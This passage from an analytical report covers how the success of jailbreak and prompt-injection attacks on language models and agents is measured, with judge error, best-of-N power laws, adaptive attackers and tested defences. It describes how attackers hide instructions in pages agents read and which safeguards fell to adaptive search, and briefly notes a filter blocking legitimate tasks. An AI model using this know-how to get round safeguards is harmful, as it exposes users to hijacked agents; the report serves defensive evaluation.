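Even with well-chosen prompts, the judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true probability that an attack succeeds. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the expected attack success rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

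Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true attack success rate, 0.5, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses, but the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These figures imply a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 for the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 for the second. The second system appears safer only because the judge errs differently on its responses.

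When success is rare, false positives can make up most of the measured rate. Suppose attacks truly succeed once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01. The measured rate is 0.0009 + 0.00999, or about 1.1%, which is about eleven times the true rate. Repeated attempts make this worse. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it will record at least one false success in 100 attempts at a goal that no attack can achieve.

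An analyst who knows the TPR and FPR can calculate α by subtracting the FPR from the measured rate and dividing the result by TPR − FPR. But she needs the TPR and FPR for the particular system and attack, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely report them.

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured attack success rate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, scored one attack on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two automated judges. After 1,000 attempts per request, the attack success rate was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. The share of requests on which the attack failed was therefore 2.4% or 12.0%, a fivefold difference.

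### Repeated attempts at the same request

Repeated attempts at a request follow the same formula as repeated starts of a diesel generator. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the other attempts, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The attacker needs only one success, so his chance of achieving the goal is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

But a test of a safeguard covers many requests, and p may differ between them. The analyst then has to apply the formula to each request and average the results, because putting the average p into the formula generally gives a different answer.

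Three hypothetical safeguards all have a single-attempt attack success rate of 1%. With the first, every request succeeds 1% of the time. With the second, the success probability varies between requests according to a Beta distribution (a family of distributions between 0 and 1) with parameters 0.1 and 9.9. With the third, 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. The table gives the share of requests with at least one success.

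| Attempts per request | Every request at 1% | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 1% |

A tester who tries each request once can't tell these safeguards apart, even with a million requests. She has to repeat the same requests.

The first of the three safeguards fails fastest. If attempts are independent, variation between requests can only slow the growth of the average success rate, because many attempts go to requests that have already succeeded. An analyst who knows only the single-attempt rate can therefore put it into the formula to get an upper limit on the average over all requests. The limit doesn't hold for an attacker who knows which requests are easiest and chooses those.

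### Why the average can follow a power law

For the Beta distribution, the share of requests that are still unbroken after k attempts falls as a power of k. The density of a Beta distribution with parameters a and b is

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) / B(a, b),

where the constant B(a, b) makes the total probability 1. The mean is a/(a + b), here 0.1/10 = 0.01. With a as small as 0.1, most of the probability lies very close to zero. About two thirds of requests succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts, and a third succeed less than once in a million.

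The unbroken share U(k) is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)ᵏ only raises the exponent of 1 − p from b − 1 to b + k − 1, so the integral has the same form as before with b + k in place of b:

U(k) = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b) = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + k) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + k)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large k, the ratio Γ(b + k)/Γ(a + b + k) is close to k^(−a), which gives

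U(k) ≈ C × k^(−a), with C = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b).

Making ten times as many attempts always multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor, here 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79. Halving the share takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many attempts.

A rough argument gives the same result without gamma functions. After k attempts, requests with p far above 1/k have nearly all succeeded and those with p far below 1/k have nearly all failed, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/k. The density of p is proportional to p^(a − 1) near zero, so that share is proportional to (1/k)^a.

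Researchers found the pattern in data before they had this explanation. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) studied an attack that tries random variations of a request until one succeeds. Across many models, −log(ASR) was close to C × k^(−a) for some constants C and a. When the attack success rate is near 1, −log(ASR) nearly equals the unbroken share, so this is the same law. The researchers used the law to predict the attack's results from a tenth of the attempts, although for some models, such as GPT-4o, success seemed to rise somewhat faster than the law predicts.

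Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the result puzzling, because the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)ᵏ, falls exponentially, much faster than any power of k. They re-examined Hughes and colleagues' attempts on 159 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. For each individual prompt, −log(ASR) did fall exponentially. The power law appeared only in the average, because a few very resistant prompts remained after attacks on the others had succeeded. They proved that a distribution of p across prompts whose density near zero behaves like p^(a − 1) produces a power law with exponent a and, under mild conditions, that only such a distribution does.

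This also explained why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with success rising faster than any power law. The attack had succeeded on every prompt within its budget, so the list contained no prompts resistant enough to slow the rise in the average success rate.

### Forecasting success at larger budgets

Testers want to predict the success rate after 10,000 attempts from a test with only 100. This is hard because a request with no success in 100 attempts may succeed once in 1,000 attempts, once in a million or never. The forecast depends heavily on how many requests of each kind there are, and 100 attempts are too few to tell them apart.

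Schaeffer and colleagues deal with this by fitting a distribution to all the requests, chosen so that the right share of requests falls below the smallest success probability the test could detect. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a straight line to the logarithms. The straight-line method would have needed 100 to 10,000 times as much computing to match that accuracy.

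Feng and colleagues tested a similar idea on real models. They made 100 attempts at each of the 159 requests in HarmBench and used the results to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts. They repeated this for twelve combinations of three automated attacks, two judges and two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. As a baseline, they put each request's measured success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where k is the number of attempts. This treats every request with no success so far as unbreakable, and its predictions were off by 12.04 percentage points on average. Fitting a Beta distribution and using its exponent to extend the measured curve cut the average error to 1.66 points. The largest error with this method was about 6 points, for a prediction of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

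They also used 200 attempts per request to predict how many attempts an attacker would need to reach a 95% success rate. For three combinations, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the attack that started behind had succeeded on 93% of requests and the other on 75%, according to the same judge. The ranking of attacks or safeguards can therefore depend on how many attempts testers allow. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that success grows slowly with more attempts when the exponent is small, although they remark that it grows quickly. Halving the share of requests still unbroken takes twice as many attempts when the exponent is 1 and 1,024 times as many when it is 0.1.

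These forecasts extend the budget only tenfold, and the attacks eventually succeeded on more than 72% of the requests in every combination. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted parameters describe one set of requests, attacked and judged in one way.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself, finding that the exponent rises with the number of attempts. He tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise inside them, which requires access to their internals. In his statistical model, the success probabilities follow a distribution close to log-normal, which has fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution. He fitted this model to at most 100 variations of each prompt, and it predicted the results for up to 10,000.

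The difference has a large effect on estimates of how many requests a safeguard will withstand. With Biroli's fitted values for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exponent is about 0.5 after 100 attempts, and 37% of prompts are still unbroken. If the exponent stayed at 0.5, 3.7% would remain unbroken after 10,000 attempts. Under Biroli's model, the exponent rises to about 1.5 by then, and 0.4% remain.

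Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually changes to exponential growth. Biroli argues that this can happen because a test set is finite. Once only the most resistant prompt is left, the average follows that prompt's exponential curve. The last part of such a curve depends more on the size of the test set than on the safeguard.

All these forecasts concern repeated attempts at a given set of requests. A developer may also want to know how a model will respond to many different requests, each sent once or a few times. The rule for an OR gate then gives the chance of at least one harmful answer from the requests' success probabilities. The requests most likely to succeed often account for most of the risk.

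Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to try to predict the largest probability p among up to 90,000. They tested versions of Anthropic's Claude on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They converted each request's p into the score −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores in each sample and extended it to higher scores.

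When the method extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The *Reactor Safety Study* had accepted errors of about that size. Over all sample sizes, however, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a single distribution to the whole sample.

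Most of these tests measured the often tiny probability of one particular harmful sentence. When Jones and colleagues instead sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions, the average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. This experiment was smaller, but it measured something closer to what a developer needs to know.

The method of Jones and colleagues relies on the requests most likely to succeed, while the curves of Feng and colleagues and of Biroli depend on the most resistant ones. A good fit at one end of the distribution is therefore little evidence of a good fit at the other. Jones and colleagues also assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the sample and that attackers do not adapt.

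### Results by number of attempts in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Some cards now give attack success rates after different numbers of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as a web page. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction.

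Developers differ in how much they publish. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) included results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single score. Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models, according to the same comparison.

The results after 100 attempts came from a benchmark that Anthropic has since retired because its models were scoring close to the maximum. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives results after 1, 10 and 15 attempts on a replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Its developers selected attacks that worked well across different models.

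The next table compares some of these results with what the formula predicts if every attempt has the same chance of success. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, come from VentureBeat.

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Prediction from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
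| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

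Every measured rate is below the prediction, as expected if some attacks or scenarios are much harder than others. The gap is small after 10 or 15 attempts for the Claude models and large after 100 or 200. Anthropic tested its own models on the IPI benchmark without additional safeguards. It tested the others through their public interfaces, which may have had additional safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on this benchmark.

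The Opus 5 card also shows that success rates can vary widely between scenarios. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, a security company, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. With extended thinking and no additional safeguards, 0.56% of the coding attempts and 0.54% of the computer-use attempts succeeded. If all scenarios were equally vulnerable, the attacker would be expected to succeed at least once in about 27 of the coding scenarios and 9 of the computer-use scenarios. It succeeded in 13 coding scenarios and one computer-use scenario. All of the roughly 15 computer-use successes came from that one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded.

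The two ways of counting can give opposite results. When Anthropic added a filter to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts per environment but reported only the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time. Depending on how those successes were distributed, most environments could have had at least one, or a few environments could have accounted for all of them.

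A measured success rate of zero can only set an upper limit on the true rate. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with 10 attempts each. If the scenarios were a random sample, this would be strong evidence that attacks would succeed within 10 attempts in fewer than about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Attempts on the same scenario aren't independent, because when one fails the next is more likely to fail too, so the total of 1,290 attempts doesn't justify a limit ten times lower.

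### What counts as another attempt

The formula for repeated attempts holds only if every attempt at a given request has the same chance of success and the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending that prompt 100 times amounts to a single attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that attempts differ only through random variation in the prompt or randomness in the model or its safeguards. It recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. In most of its tests the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1, so for a typical request nearly every attempt produced a new response. A ratio close to zero would mean that most attempts were repeats. But differently worded responses don't show that attempts are independent, since a model can vary the wording of its refusals while refusing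 for the same reason each time.

Attempts also stop being independent if the attacker learns from his failures, in which case success can grow faster than the formula predicts.

Outside a test, the developer can limit k. Anthropic notes that its tests give the attacker more attempts than most real attackers would have, because repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability p and that, after each failure, the developer bans the account with probability d. The attacker either succeeds on the first attempt or fails, avoids a ban and is back where he started. His chance S of succeeding before a ban therefore satisfies S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives

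S = p / (p + d − pd).

For p = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the attacker has a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned, compared with a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts without bans. For a more resistant request with p = 0.0001, the chance with bans is 0.2%, compared with 63% over 10,000 attempts without them. Bans help most when each attempt is unlikely to work, and they don't help when the first attempt succeeds.

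An attacker can open new accounts. At p = 0.01, his chance of success rises from 17% with one account to 84% with ten, assuming the developer doesn't connect them. A ban limits the attempts per account, but the total still depends on how many accounts he can obtain. A rate limit, which restricts how many requests an account can send in a given time, only slows him down. At ten requests an hour, 100 attempts take ten hours. That delay matters only if he is in a hurry or the developer uses the time to detect him.

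An analyst using one of these figures in a fault tree therefore has to decide whether a demand on the safeguard is a single attempt, an account or an attacker. In the example with bans, the failure probability is 1% per attempt, 17% per account and 84% for an attacker with ten accounts. Multiplying the 1% by the number of attackers would underestimate the expected number of successful attackers by a factor of 84.

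In some settings the developer can't limit k. Anyone can download the five models Biroli tested and run them on their own computer, where there are no accounts to ban. Account bans also do little against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need an account. As Anthropic explains, a single instruction on a public web page can affect any agent that reads the page. Each visit is another attempt, so the number of attempts depends on how many people send their agents there.

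## Attackers who know the safeguard and adapt to it

A real attacker can read a refusal, guess what caused it and change the next attempt, but the formula for repeated attempts doesn't account for this learning. A test is static if the testers fix the attacks in advance, and adaptive if the attacker designs or changes them in response to the safeguard. Several safeguards have had attack success rates close to 0% in a static test and above 90% in an adaptive one, so an analyst needs to know why the results differ before using either number.

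### Knowledge, feedback and design

Testers can strengthen an attack in three ways without touching the safeguard:

- They can tell the attacker more about the safeguard, from nothing at all to its full code.
- They can give more feedback after each attempt, such as the whole response or a filter's confidence score.
- They can design the attack for this safeguard instead of reusing one made for another target.

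Published tests define static, or non-adaptive, attackers differently, so an analyst can't infer what the attacker knew from the word "static" alone. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) calls a test non-adaptive if the testers optimise their attacks using feedback from the undefended model and then try them on the defended one. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, use a non-adaptive attacker who doesn't know the defence. Their adaptive attacker knows how the defence reaches its decisions and gets up to ten rounds of feedback. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), even the static attacker knows every technical detail except secret credentials.

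Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested the effect of changing only what the attacker knew about the safeguard. They ran an automated search for attacks against MELON, a safeguard that runs an AI agent twice to detect hidden instructions. The search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about MELON and in 95% with a full description of it.

Testers can isolate the effect of feedback by withholding it while allowing the same number of attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) did this in three scenarios with a limit of 15 attempts. An attacking model that could see its earlier attempts and the responses to them succeeded in 13 of 36 trials. Without that history, it succeeded in none of 36. *CoER* (2026) found a smaller effect with a trained attacker limited to three injections per case. The attack success rate was 38.8% with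 feedback and 29.6% without it. The effect may have been smaller because three attempts leave little room for learning.

What an attacker learns in one scenario can also help it in the next. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had Google's Gemini 4 Argon attack the less robust Gemini 3.8 Flash in 100 scenarios, with 150 attempts in each. Argon succeeded in 65% of the scenarios when it started each one without advice, and in 95% when it could draw on a growing record of what had worked in earlier scenarios. Access to the target's reasoning made less difference. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, this access raised its success rate from 27% to 39% against another copy of itself and from 0% to 8% against Argon.

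Selecting attacks with the safeguard in mind can help the attacker a great deal, but sometimes it barely helps. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared attacks selected with and without the safeguard in mind, at equal budgets. It measured the risk remaining with the safeguard in place on a scale from 0 to 1. When attacks were selected with the safeguard in mind, this risk rose from 0.57 to 0.87 for the model Gemma 3 and from 0.48 to 0.64 for Gemma 4. For Qwen 3.8 it rose only from 0.037 to 0.044, and at smaller budgets the attacks selected without the safeguard in mind did slightly better.

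In their benchmark, Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences, which worked again in 67% of trials on the original target but in only 12% on other models. When the target could see earlier attempts instead of starting afresh each time, the attack success rate fell from 57% to 31%, and to 15% when the attacker had instructions written for that kind of target. These results suggest that feedback can help the defender too, and that an attack designed for a target isn't always more successful.

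### Eight defences against prompt injection

In an early adaptive study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences, including filters, warnings in the agent's instructions and extra training. The attacker had full access to the internals of the agent and the defence, and optimised a separate attack for each of 100 test cases. Zhan and colleagues tested all eight defences on an agent built on the small open model Vicuna-7B, and six on one built on Llama3-8B.

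The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence on both the Vicuna and Llama agents. The best defence had cut the success rate of standard attacks on the Vicuna agent from 56% to 12%. One filter had flagged 61% of the standard attacks, but only 1% of the adaptive ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

These results show that the defences could be broken, but not how much protection each one gave. Standard attacks on the undefended Llama agent succeeded only 9% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time even when the agent had a defence, so most of the increase must come from the stronger attack. To measure how much a defence protects the agent, testers also need to run the adaptive attack without the defence.

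### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made that comparison for many of the safeguards they tested. Their study came out in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked twelve published safeguards. For most of these, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%, and Data Sentinel's had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

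They used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient-based attacker used the model's internals to calculate promising changes to the attack. The published settings of this method call for 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all.
- An attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, had 32 sessions of five attempts for each case.
- A search attacker had a language model revise earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
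- More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

For each safeguard they chose the attacks they expected to work best. The results were as follows, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model for the four filters:

- Three safeguards that add instructions to the prompt: 95% or more for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 98% for RPO.
- Three that train the model to resist attacks: 100% for Circuit Breakers, 96% for MetaSecAlign, and success in every tested case for StruQ.
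- Four filters: 90% for Protect AI, 94% for PromptGuard, 90% for Model Armor and 71% for PIGuard.
- Two that rely on a check hidden from the attacker: 95% for MELON, and a bypass in every case for Data Sentinel.

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing all twelve rates, because the tests used different tasks and criteria. But seven of the safeguards faced the same search attacker in the same 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for AI agents. The next table compares a single fixed attack with the search attacker on two models.

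| Safeguard | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
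| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the search succeeded in 100% of scenarios without it and 99% with it. On GPT-5 Mini it reduced the success rate from 75% to 47%. No safeguard on GPT-5 Mini had an attack success rate as high as the 90% in the headline result, though Nasr and colleagues predict that more attempts in parallel would raise those rates too. The 81% for Protect AI isn't quite comparable with the 75% for no safeguard, because the researchers left out some tasks that the filter made impossible.

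PIGuard's attack success rate was low, but the Gemini agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a safeguard. Part of the protection may come from blocking so much legitimate work.

The difference between the fixed attack and the search also partly reflects the number of attempts. The search could make up to 800, although it usually needed far fewer. In the scenarios where it succeeded, it took a median of 13 queries against the unprotected Gemini agent and 58 against the unprotected GPT-5 Mini agent. Separating the effect of adaptation from that of persistence still requires a control group with the same number of attempts but no feedback, as in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

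Defences for image classifiers had the same history before 2021. Nasr and colleagues recount that researchers published defences against slightly altered images that a classifier would mislabel, and that others regularly broke those defences with variants of known attacks.

### What the human competition measured

The competition had 40 challenges. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded to each submission. They weren't told whether a defence was present, but between them they still beat every challenge.

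The share of individual submissions that succeeded was much lower. On the challenges with MELON, it ranged from 0.0% to 2.4%, depending on the model. If participants beat all of these challenges, a rate that rounds to 0.0% means that some submissions succeeded, but fewer than one in 2,000. An analyst who counted a challenge as lost once anyone had beaten it could report a 100% success rate for the same competition.

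Neither figure describes a typical skilled attacker, because the submissions include beginners' attempts and possibly many repeats of the same text, while the 100% combines the efforts of hundreds of people. Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the search attacker on 29 scenarios. The participants together succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69% of them. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower rates than the search.

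Success rates per submission depend on the rules of the contest as well as on the safeguard. Submissions succeeded more often with some defences than without them. With Spotlighting, for example, 44% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 29% without it. Spotlighting probably did not weaken the model. Different people may have attempted the two challenges, and the prizes rewarded brevity, so anyone who found a successful attack had a reason to submit shorter versions of it.

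### From the first round to the fifteenth

Jain and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how much an evaluation misses if it stops after the first attempt. In each of its 21 scenarios, an attacking model controls some of the text that a defending model reads, and wins if the defender breaks a rule of its task, for instance by revealing a password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including itself, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 contests.

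| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

An earlier version of the study, presented at the ICML conference, gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for the success rate after 15 rounds. The rate was still rising when the contests stopped, so 15 rounds isn't a natural limit.

Repeated attempts alone could explain much of this rise. If each attempt on Gemini independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 14% of the time, not far below the measured 16.8%. The control comparing attacks with and without history is therefore better evidence of adaptation than the main result, although it covers only three scenarios.

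The average also hides large differences between scenarios. In one where the defender had to protect a password, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3 of 60. In another, where the attacker invented an authority, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 and Claude in none. The average for all 21 scenarios would mislead a developer who uses a model for only one of these tasks.

### Can a static rate predict anything about a determined attacker?

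Nasr and colleagues argue that success in static tests gives "a false sense of security". They report that the defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. The results for GPT-5 Mini support this. The fixed attack had a 0% success rate in all eight rows of the table above, so nobody could have used it to predict the search's success rates, which ranged from 47% to 81%.

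A low static rate may still be weak evidence that one system is harder to break than another. For the four models that Nasr and colleagues tested without an added safeguard, the fixed attack succeeded in 0%, 5%, 30% and 35% of scenarios, and the search in 75%, 96%, 100% and 100%, so the order was the same apart from the tie at 100%. PIGuard, with a static rate of 0% or 1% on all four models, also had the lowest adaptive rate on three of them. But a low static rate gives no usable estimate of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

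The opposing view is that adaptive rates describe a worst case that few real attackers reach. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, include a related argument among the alternatives to their own position, that protection which works only some of the time may be enough in practice. The design of the adaptive tests gives the opposing view some support. Nasr and colleagues assumed large computing resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They also gave the search attacker each filter's confidence score, which a commercial product doesn't have to reveal. Zhan and colleagues' attacker needed access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only if the developer publishes the model.

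But some of the attacks required few resources. Against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 14 queries, and a commercially available language model wrote the attempts. Zhang and colleagues allowed no access to the defence's internals and only ten rounds of feedback, and an ordinary attacker could test ten versions of a web page. The attacks still succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against ten defences for agents that see only screenshots and against eleven for agents that also read the page's code.

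An adaptive test gives a lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve with the same access and budget, within the test's sampling error, so "worst case" is also the wrong name for the adaptive rate. The search attacker's 69% on the 29 shared scenarios looked like a worst case until people reached 100%. Rando and colleagues explain why testers can't find the true worst case for language models. Research on image classifiers usually limited the attacker to tiny changes in an image, which gave researchers a well-defined set of attacks to search, whereas someone attacking a language model can use any text.

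### Whether a rate near 100% is stable enough to use

One advantage of using a rate close to 100% in a fault tree is that a stronger attacker can hardly raise it. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by running attackers of different strength against the same models. They switched off the defences outside the models and chose harmless actions as goals so that a model's reluctance to do harm wouldn't affect the results. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the attacker succeeded. The attacker had 150 attempts per scenario in the first three columns and 320 in the last.

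| Defender | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks | Gemini 4 Argon attacks | Argon attacks, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |

The choice of attacker makes little difference for Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An analyst who entered 0.9 or 1 as its failure probability would be wrong by about a tenth at most for any of these attackers, far less than the factor of ten that reactor analysts accepted. But for Gemini 4 Argon, testers with only the two weaker attackers would have reported an attack success rate of 0%, while a stronger attacker with a larger budget succeeded in a third of the scenarios.

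Repeated measurements also give roughly the same result when attack success rates are high. For Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kurakin and colleagues report 89% in one comparison and 83% in another with the same stated settings. A six-point difference is unimportant at that level, but it could determine whether a rate near zero counts as acceptable.

A high attack success rate still does not meet the requirement that the number stay the same when somebody changes the design. Argon broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99% of scenarios and its own model in 34%, so a developer who replaces one with the other can no longer rely on the old rate. The new rate can also change when a better attacker appears. Kurakin and colleagues found that models with better general hacking skills tended to be better at prompt injection, so the attack success rate measured for a safeguard could rise while the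 safeguard stays the same.

When attack success rates are near 100%, they also no longer show which safeguards take more effort to break. Against Spotlighting, the search succeeded in 99% of scenarios on both Gemini 2.5 Pro and MetaSecAlign, but the median number of queries was 14 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37 on MetaSecAlign. An analyst can use a failure probability of 1 for an attacker with that access and budget, but can't infer from it how a less persistent attacker would fare.

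### Safeguards that held under adaptive attack

The twelve broken safeguards don't include designs in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues left these out because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the scenarios. If an agent has already decided to read a calendar and write a summary, an instruction hidden in the calendar can't add a payment to the plan. Such a design removes some attacks from the fault tree, so nobody needs to estimate their success rates.

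Many useful tasks don't allow a fixed plan. For example, an agent told to add a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one has to act on what the email says. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews several designs that restrict an agent's actions from outside the model. One of them, CaMeL, completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks under attack, with no successful injections of the kind it covers. An undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL doesn't prevent misleading text in a summary, and its developers showed ways information could still leak.

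Narisetty and colleagues tested another of these designs, Progent, which checks each action against a set of rules before the agent can carry it out. They ran each test three times on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The average attack success rate was 25.8% without Progent, 4.2% with it under a standard attack, and 2.6% with it under an attack written to get around it. Progent's developers, using a stronger model, had reported rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% under their own adaptive attacks.

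This is encouraging but limited evidence. The attacker designed the attack for the safeguard, but used a single fixed template and didn't revise it in response to feedback. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which suggests it was weak, and Narisetty and colleagues think its disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. In one of the three sets of tasks, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so the result depends on the other two. The study hasn't been peer-reviewed, and it comes from a company that builds security tools of this kind. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many calls to the model per task.

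*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a larger test, in which an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations and used feedback to revise its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user could see it, which let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

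Those attacks weren't independent, because the attacker chose each one based on the last, so they don't set a reliable limit on the leak rate for another attacker. The task also suited a program, since the developer knew in advance which secrets had to stay hidden. It is much harder to write code that recognises every harmful answer about chemistry.

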